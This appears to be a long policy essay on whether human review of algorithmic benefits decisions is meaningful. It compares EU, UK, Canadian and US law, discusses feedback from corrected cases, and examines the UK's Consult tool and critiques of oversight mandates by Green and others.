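The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include those listed in Annex III. That list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A program that leads to suspended payments is probably on the list, if it counts as AI. A program that only follows rules written by people probably doesn't count as AI, so the Act might not have covered Robodebt's averaging at all.

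The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns the company or agency that supplies the system. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives an agency that uses the system its own duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a system in Annex III makes or assists in a decision about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. This last duty would help a claimant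 who gets a letter asking for bank statements and doesn't know that a computer selected her.

Neither Article requires an official to approve every output of a benefits system. The Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before an authority acts on them, so its drafters could have written a similar rule for benefits systems. The Articles also set no maximum caseload, so an agency could give the official with 200 flags to review an override button and a training course and claim to have complied. A regulator could answer that "support" must include enough time, but Article 26 also leaves the agency free to organise its own resources.

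Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance. They argue that its focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias, and that the duty to make overseers aware of it will be hard to enforce. They are probably right, because much deference seems to come from workload and fear of blame. A supplier can add an on-screen warning about automation bias, but only the agency can reduce the number of flags to review, for example from 200 to 30.

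Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, according to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR. The assessment must cover human oversight and arrangements for complaints. A regulator can then compare it with what staff actually do.

### A right to an explanation, even with a human involved

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can demand an explanation of any decision the agency takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR doesn't give claimants this right. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 86* doesn't include "solely", so the agency can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that an official approved it.

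The explanation required by Article 86 must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right to an explanation, and in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) it says the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 provides no human review or appeal. A claimant who learns that the program misread her wages still has to find a procedure in national law for challenging the decision. National or EU law can also create exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

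### What applies in December 2026

The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them.

| Provision | Who has to act | What a claimant gets | Starts for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Supplier | A system that officials can understand and override | 2 December 2027 |
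| Article 26 | Agency | A competent overseer, and notice that AI is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Agency, when the person asks | An explanation | Formally 2 August 2026, but disputed |

An agency that puts a system into service before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. A benefits office could install a fraud model in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before these duties take effect.

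It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the Omnibus did not expressly move it. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads the Article as following the high-risk timetable in practice. That reading makes sense, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk was postponed. A claimant could reply that the Article defines the systems it covers by their listing in Annex III, which already exists. If someone requests an explanation before December 2027, the agency will probably dispute that the Article applies yet.

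Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Giving suppliers time to prepare is reasonable, but it is less obvious why a benefits office needs a technical standard before it can assign a trained official or tell claimants that it uses AI.

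The Omnibus also softened a general duty on training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had sufficient knowledge. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package that would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to make clearer when organisations may automate decisions. The GDPR changes are still under negotiation, and the German security firm usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027. Government decisions would probably change little, because the proposal keeps the exception for decisions that legislation authorises.

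### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU and has now rewritten this part. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general ban and allows organisations to make solely automated decisions by default. The tighter restrictions apply only when a decision uses *special categories* of data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Decisions about disability benefits will often involve such data, though legislation can authorise automation there too.

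Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must give the person affected information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

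Under this wording, the official with 200 flags probably doesn't provide meaningful involvement. The British data protection regulator's earlier warning about reviewers who routinely agree with the system supports this reading. However, ministers can make regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, about what counts as meaningful involvement. This could produce a clear rule, such as a minimum time per case, but it also lets a government that runs large automated systems set the test those systems have to pass.

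*Unequal Uncertainty* cites critics who think the Act is ambiguous and encourages token human involvement. As under the GDPR, agencies have an incentive to claim that a human was involved, because they then owe the claimant none of the four safeguards that these provisions require for fully automated decisions.

The Act also limits the right to "meaningful information about the logic" to solely automated decisions. A claimant who suspects that the official is rubber-stamping the program's flags would like to see how the program works, to show how little the official added. But the agency can refuse by claiming that a human decided, so she has to prove that the official added little before she can get some of the evidence for it.

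### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal government policy that has bound most federal departments since 2020. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system's impact from level I (little or none) to level IV (very high, possibly irreversible). At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. The Directive also requires notice, a meaningful explanation and information about how to challenge the decision, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

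Under the scoring rules, taking other precautions can remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. The questionnaire converts risk into a percentage of the maximum score, with level III starting above 50 per cent. It also awards points for precautions such as consultation, data checks and a log of overrides. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. Suppose that a fraud system scores 58 per cent. With good precautions, the result falls to about 49 per cent, which is level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. The precautions may well be worth having, but none of them requires a person to read an individual claimant's file.

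If the system stays at level III, the official with the 200 flags seems to satisfy the requirement, because the Directive doesn't specify how much thought a final decision requires. Claimants can't enforce the Directive as they would a statute. They can ask the Federal Court to review the decision itself, although the court may pay little attention to the software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that the refusal was based on AI. The judge held that a visa officer had made the decision using input assembled by software, and that the court only had to consider whether the decision was reasonable.

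### American instructions and older rights

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 to replace the Biden administration's M-24-10. The memorandum sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also covers decisions that affect access to important government services.

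Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system. M-24-10 had gone further in some respects. It required agencies to notify people whom AI had negatively affected and, in some cases, to let them opt out in favour of a human.

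The definition works well for the official with 200 flags because it depends on how much the decision relies on the output, so an agency gains little by adding a signature. Enforcement is much weaker, because each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice after giving written reasons. The memorandum also covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied directly to Michigan's fraud system or Idaho's Medicaid budgets, which state officials ran.

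American claimants may get more from the right to a hearing, which is older than any of these systems. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. They can present their case in person, question hostile witnesses and receive a decision with reasons from somebody impartial. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, so the protection depends on what the person stands to lose and how much a hearing would reduce errors. Where *Goldberg* applies, recipients have a right to a hearing whether a computer, an official or both decided to stop the payment.

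### Who could prove that nobody looked

The claimant sees one suspension with an official's name on it. To show that the official approved it without reviewing it, someone needs evidence about the other 199 cases, and the agency holds nearly all of that evidence. It includes how long each file stayed open, what the screen displayed, how often the official rejected a flag and what targets managers had set.

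European law gives claimants some help. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the agency should have to show that its review is real. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), decided in 2023, the Court of Justice held that people can find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. A claimant might learn that nobody had opened her wage records before the suspension. She, or a non-profit organisation she authorises, could then complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the logs for every case.

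| Law | Does approving 200 flags a day count as human involvement? | Who could show otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably not, if the official can't consider the files | Data protection authority or court |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the oversight may be inadequate | Market surveillance authority, once the duties apply |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not, unless ministers define it otherwise | Data protection regulator or court |
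| Canadian Directive | Probably yes | Government auditors; a court can review the decision |
| US M-25-21 | The signature makes little difference | The agency itself, OMB or an inspector general |

Anyone can complain to a *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. The Omnibus also lets equality bodies and similar institutions obtain documents through the authority when they need them for their work. These bodies could compare hundreds of approvals, which a single claimant can't do.

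Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, however. If an agency suspends a payment in January and a tribunal hears the claimant's appeal in September, the agency may already have deleted the records of what the official looked at. The EDPS and the law firm DLA Piper both advise organisations to log overrides. An agency that wants to prove its review is real should also record which documents officials opened before they agreed with the program.

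Even complete logs need interpretation. A low override rate proves little by itself, and an official may have been away from the desk while a file stayed open for ten minutes. Blind review of a random sample of flags would be stronger evidence. If the blind reviewers rejected 30 of 200 flags and the official had rejected two, the agency would struggle to describe the official's approval as an independent judgment.

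A claimant who mainly wants her money back is usually better off appealing against the suspension on its merits. A tribunal can look at her payslips and restore the payment without deciding whether the official who approved the algorithm's flag meaningfully reviewed it. The agency may then go on approving flags as before.

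## Whether corrected cases change the system

A successful appeal changes the system only if someone learns why the algorithm's output was wrong, sees that other outputs are wrong for the same reason, and has the authority to act.

### From one override to a changed rule

In the housing office, the official who keeps the woman's allowance going would first log the reason ("address out of date"). Complaints staff and whoever handles tribunal cases would enter their results in the same log, because otherwise each team sees only its own few cases. Every month an analyst would count the errors logged for each reason and compare them with the number of similar cases, since forty errors about old addresses are a serious fault among 400 such cases but a minor one among 40,000.

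The analyst then has to find someone who can remove the cause, and that person often works outside the office.

| What the log shows | Possible repair | Who can usually order it |
|---|---|---|
| Many old addresses | Correct the records, or phone before stopping a payment | Office manager |
| Extra points for every woman | Change the scoring rule | Ministry that wrote it |
| Most errors among people with irregular earnings | Retrain the model, or stop using it for them | Agency, with its supplier |
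| A method with no legal basis | Withdraw the program and repay people | Agency head or minister |

An office manager can correct addresses in a few weeks. Withdrawing a program is much harder because the agency has to admit its mistake and may owe money to everyone affected, including people who never objected. Fixing only future cases does nothing for those people, so the agency also has to review old ones, as Michigan did when it re-examined its fraud findings.

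Managers may also prefer not to act on what the log shows. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) proposes that governments set limits before they switch a system on, including levels of poor performance at which they must review or pause it. Such a limit could give objections some force even when managers are unwilling to act. Suppose the housing office normally loses 10 appeals a month. Chance alone would produce a month with 20 or more only about once in 24 years, so a rule that pauses the program at 20 would rarely pause it by accident. But some of the normal 10 may come from a fault that has been there since the first day, which the rule would never catch, so the office also needs a fixed limit based on how many errors it will tolerate.

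Some agencies have no measured error rate to compare with such a ceiling. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a rule-based program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when deciding who qualifies for welfare. A complaint about a decision goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible. The supplier receives incident reports, but a participant in the study could not tell whether these described wrong decisions or only technical faults. The city's own rights assessment included a question about which error measures it used. The answer was that errors happen, but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

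de Troya and colleagues infer that staff may settle complaints one at a time, in which case nobody would see a pattern or ask the supplier for a change. They describe how harm could come about and did not find that it had. Still, a city that hasn't counted its errors has little basis for calling them marginal.

Robodebt is the documented case of corrected decisions failing to change the system. The department's leaders had the tribunal's reasons and the authority to act on them, but left the system alone. Michigan's agency did stop letting MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself. In both places, the corrected cases provided evidence of the problem, but people outside the agency had to force it to act.

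### What a program learns from its reviewers

An agency with a good log could retrain its program on officials' final decisions without using an analyst. The program would then learn from the officials' overrides but also from their mistakes, because any output that an official wrongly accepted would enter the training data as a correct answer.

In the earlier worked example, 1,000 of the program's 10,000 outputs are wrong. Officials correct 240 of these and wrongly override 90 of the right ones. If the agency treats the officials' decisions as the truth, it will find that the program agreed with them in 9,670 cases and report an accuracy of 96.7 per cent, when the real figure is 90 per cent. The program appears more accurate when officials check it less. If they had deferred every time, the agency would have measured an accuracy of 100 per cent.

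Retraining builds the same mistake into the next version. Consider tenants who are all entitled to their allowance and have only an old address against them. A program that learns to predict the final decision will recommend whatever officials did most often in such cases. If officials correct a share c of these wrong stops, the other 1 − c stay in the data as proper ones, and the new program drops the error only if

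c > 1/2.

At the 24 per cent of the worked example, the new program would go on stopping these tenants' payments, now with the officials' apparent agreement. (A program that gives a score instead of a yes or no would at least lower the score a little.)

Reviewers' prejudices can also end up in the program, in a stronger form. Suppose officials are readier to believe tenants with familiar surnames:

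| | Familiar surname | Foreign surname |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stops | 500 | 500 |
| Corrected by officials | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) |
| Left in the data as proper stops | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
| New program's recommendation | Keep paying | Stop |

The officials helped both groups, but very unequally. The retrained program helps only the first group, if it can tell the two apart, perhaps by postcode. Removing surnames from the data therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

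Training is safer on cases settled independently of the program's output, such as those decided by blind reviewers or by a document like a lease, but these cases are expensive to collect. If the office sends 500 cases to blind reviewers and finds 50 errors, it can estimate the program's error rate at about 7 to 13 per cent, but 50 errors of different kinds are not many to train on. For most benefit offices, having a person read the log and change a rule is probably a better way to fix the problems that objections reveal than automatic retraining.

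### An algorithm that reads the public's objections

In a public consultation, the government asks people what they think of a proposed policy, so they can object to the rule itself instead of the decision in one person's case. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a sample of the responses, list the themes, and go through all of them to count how often each theme appears.

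Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, does most of this work. It proposes themes for each question, and policy officials edit and approve the list. A language model then assigns one or more themes to every answer. In the evaluations, officials saw each answer next to its assigned themes and could change them. Because an algorithm now sorts objections before they reach officials, human reviewers have to check whether the themes it assigned are correct.

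Evaluators measure this with the F1 score. Let P be the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer agrees with, and R the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a reviewer finds two themes in an answer and the tool finds only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. Evaluators average the scores over all the answers.

In March 2025, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues reported the first test on a live consultation, about Scottish rules for non-surgical cosmetic procedures, in *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for a review of the water industry. The largest test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits.

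| Consultation | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) | Answers reviewers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | – | 60% |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 | 73% |

These are good scores for a task on which sensible people disagree. But at least in the DWP test, the reviewers started from Consult's answers, which weakens the claim that Consult agrees with people better than they agree with each other. Suppose two reviewers each change 27 per cent of the answers at random. Each will match the tool 73 per cent of the time, but both will leave the same answer unchanged only 53 per cent of the time. The reviewers would therefore agree with the tool more than with each other, even though their changes meant nothing. The DWP's paired reviewers gave identical themes to 65 per cent of answers,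 so their changes were probably not random, but the design still favours the tool. Experts also gave feedback on the themes between the round with two reviewers and the round with one, which makes the two scores harder to compare.

Results from a similar tool at the Department for Transport suggest how much it can matter whether people start from the AI's answer. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool's sorting scored 0.75 when compared with the work of people who had not seen its output, and 0.93 when compared with the work of people who had amended that output. The tool also found about 75 per cent of the themes that people had drawn up on their own, and 90 per cent of the themes on lists they had made by revising the tool's list. The two tests used different questions, so deference may explain only part of the gap. But a department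 that treated the amended answers as correct, or trained on them, would be in the same position as the housing office with its 96.7 per cent.

For the water review, the government also reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking. At 23 seconds an answer, the median in the Scottish test, experts could check about 3,400 answers in 22 hours.

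### How corrections changed Consult

The Scottish evaluation led to the clearest documented case of a procedure changing after reviewers' corrections. Reviewers could mark an answer "Other" if it made a point that was missing from the list. They used the label 793 times, while the AI tool, Consult, used it 47 times, so the tool was poor at detecting points missing from its list. When the reviewers looked again, they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of these points, which were lost as the list was shortened. They concluded that they should have trusted the AI's first themes more.

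Makinson and colleagues recommended starting from a longer list and having two people review each answer. Five months later, DWP officials chose their themes from a long list, and pairs of reviewers checked 17,000 answers. In the next round, reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of answers "None of the above", whereas the Scottish reviewers had added "Other" to 14 per cent. The topics and instructions differed, so the better procedure may not explain the whole difference.

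This worked because the log was complete, the people who read it had built the tool, and nobody lost money or reputation by changing it. A benefits agency rarely has all of these advantages. Also, officials made the corrections, and the people who had answered the consultations had no part in checking whether Consult represented their answers accurately.

### What happens to unusual views

About 3,200 of the 70,738 answers in the DWP's main round (4.5 per cent) made a point that the list of themes did not cover. The Incubator for AI found that this happened equally often to people with and without a disability, which is reassuring. Its test of whether Consult ranked the themes correctly left out any theme with fewer than 5 per cent of the answers to a question, reasoning that rare themes hardly affect the overall interpretation.

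Officials consult to find out what they have missed as well as to measure opinion, and one person may be enough to show them. The scholar who saw in 2017 that income averaging would produce false debts was raising a rare, technical objection. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, it could easily have ended up under "Other" or a broad theme such as "concerns about accuracy".

The traditional method is not clearly better for people who make rare points. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends drawing up themes from 100 to 200 responses. If one respondent in 500 makes a particular point, a sample of 200 has only a 33 per cent chance of including it. An AI tool at least processes every answer. The department's tool also picks out rare themes separately, as "golden insights", which seems a sensible precaution, though officials still have to read them.

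Reviewers' corrections can also change the ranking of common views. On one Scottish question, Consult assigned 318 answers to theme A and 277 to theme B, making A the most common. After the reviewers' changes, B led by 329 to 250. The evaluation treats this as a small movement because each theme moved by only one place, but a minister who asked for the most common view would have got a different answer.

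Consult also did poorly at first on answers sent through a campaign website, in which people described what losing a disability benefit would do to their lives. It scored 0.42 and 0.46 when compared with two reviewers, who scored only about 0.48 when compared with each other. In a later round it scored about 0.86, perhaps because experts had revised the themes. Organisations that responded to the water review had extra protection because the team read their responses in detail by hand.

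Sorting responses accurately gives people no influence if the government has already decided. In *DWP launches entirely bogus Green Paper consultation*, Disability Rights UK objected that ministers intended to legislate within months whatever people answered, and declined to give its usual recommendation to take part. The Department for Work and Pensions later published the themes and its next steps. None of the evaluations examines whether an answer changed a policy, which would be a far better test of a consultation than the F1 score, a measure of sorting accuracy.

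### The case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green thinks governments should stop treating human review as the main protection against bad algorithms. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Hardly any cite evidence that people can do what the policies require.

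Green first claims that human reviewers mostly can't correct an algorithm's mistakes. People are bad at judging which outputs are wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. The task is also strange, because an agency buys a program that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to check the predictions.

Green's second claim is that requiring human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, even if reviewers can't catch its errors. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the accuracy of a risk score used in sentencing but allowed it because judges kept their discretion. It then upheld the sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate.

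Reviewers also give their superiors someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, and the police chief went on television and blamed the investigation rather than the technology. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have investigated better, but had not chosen the system.

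In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. That part protects the driver, but the operator protects the system and the people responsible for it by taking the blame. A benefits official who approves 200 flags a day could easily be blamed in this way if a newspaper finds a family that wrongly lost its income, because the official's name is on the decision.

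In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) object to the reasoning used to put officials in the loop. Engineers used to draw up "MABA-MABA" lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they notice that an algorithm lacks something, such as judgment, and add a human to supply it, forgetting that the combination has faults of its own, such as the human's deference to the algorithm.

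Unlike Green, Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person or a machine should decide. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility or slowing things down. An official who is there to hear the tenant needs a telephone and the power to restart a payment, while one who is there to catch bad data needs the original file. An official who is there to take the blame only has to be named. If a law just requires "human oversight", the agency can choose the least expensive role.

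In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to have a human decide: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, individual treatment, and the effects on other people. Huq concludes that none of them justifies such a right, partly because human decisions often fail by the same standards. Huq would usually prefer an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. That right would have suited Robodebt's victims, whose basic complaint was that the method was wrong. It would do less for the woman in the housing case, since a program can be well calibrated on average and still lack the information that her partner left in March.

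### Approval before use

Green's alternative starts before an agency adopts anything. The agency first has to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses should be banned outright, and Green puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
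|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people; algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people; algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency whose plan includes human review would have to show that the review works. It would test the algorithm and human reviewers together, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring afterwards, such as by checking overrides for racial disparities. Elected representatives or the public would then have to approve the published justification. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and with the council's permission.

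The obvious reply to Green is that imperfect review still spares people harm. In the worked example, 240 tenants keep an allowance they would have lost, even though the officials missed 760 others. Green does not want to remove reviewers and leave the algorithm in charge. The dispute is over how often the promise of review persuades a government to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

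Suppose a housing office's officials would make 400 wrong decisions a year without a program, while the program would make 1,000 alone and 850 with review. A law requiring review prevents 150 errors a year if the office would have bought the program anyway, but adds 450 if the program was approved only because review was promised. Across many such offices, the law adds more errors than it prevents if the promise led to the purchase in more than a quarter of them.

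Green shows courts and agencies using human discretion to defend algorithmic systems, but doesn't estimate how often this defence makes a difference. Robodebt is a partial counterexample, because the Australian government adopted a terrible system while openly removing the human work. Newer evidence also shows reviewers doing better than they did in the studies Green had. In a randomised trial in Colorado, child-welfare teams seemed to decide better with a score than without one, which is close to the proof Green asks for. On balance, Green's demand for evidence holds up better against the newer research than the claim that people can't do the job.

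### Who checks the people who approve

Prior approval depends on what the approvers know. The Dutch city that uses Avola already has something like Green's procedure. Its staff assess an algorithm's risks and report the results to the aldermen, the city's political executives, who answer to the elected council. The aldermen then approve or reject the system before it is used. But the assessment for Avola contained no error figures, so the aldermen could have followed every step and still approved the system without anyone knowing its error rate. According to a member of staff, the city lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment thoroughly. It also lacked the capacity to involve citizens or civil society groups, although the assessment method intends them to be involved.

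Green's other suggestion, an American procedure in which agencies publish a proposed rule and must respond to public comments, has a similar weakness. If thousands of people comment on a proposed algorithm, an agency may well use a tool like Consult to sort the comments. If only one commenter, perhaps an engineer, has found a flaw, the agency will learn of it only if somebody reads the unusual answers. People who have never heard of the proposal won't comment, and they may be the ones who later receive the algorithm's letters.

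Public *algorithm registers*, websites on which a government lists the algorithms it uses, are supposed to help with this. The Dutch city's register covers 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones. The entry for Avola describes its data and legal basis, states that a caseworker makes the final decision, and explains how to complain. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups what they could learn from it.

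The participants could not learn much from the register entry about how well the system worked. The entry said "yes", the city had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but it did not give the findings. One participant pointed out that readers couldn't see the conditions in which caseworkers used their discretion, such as time pressure or having to justify disagreement. An ombudsman's researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The participants also added complaint routes that the entry had left out, including the ombudsman, the data protection authority and the civil courts.

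Eight people and one program are a small basis for judging registers in general. An earlier study that de Troya and colleagues cite found that registers have a "disciplinary effect", because to fill in an entry, officials have to find out which algorithms they run and what the risks are. Registers may also be less useful to a person whose benefit has stopped, who needs to know about her own case, than to ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners, who need something to compare it with.

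Registers currently describe mostly how a system is supposed to work. An entry could also give the number of overrides and successful objections in the past year, the most common reasons for them, and the last change to the system that resulted from them. A claimant's adviser could then see whether 300 other people had won on the same ground, which Robodebt's debtors could not find out. The Dutch city could not complete such an entry for Avola until it began counting the errors.
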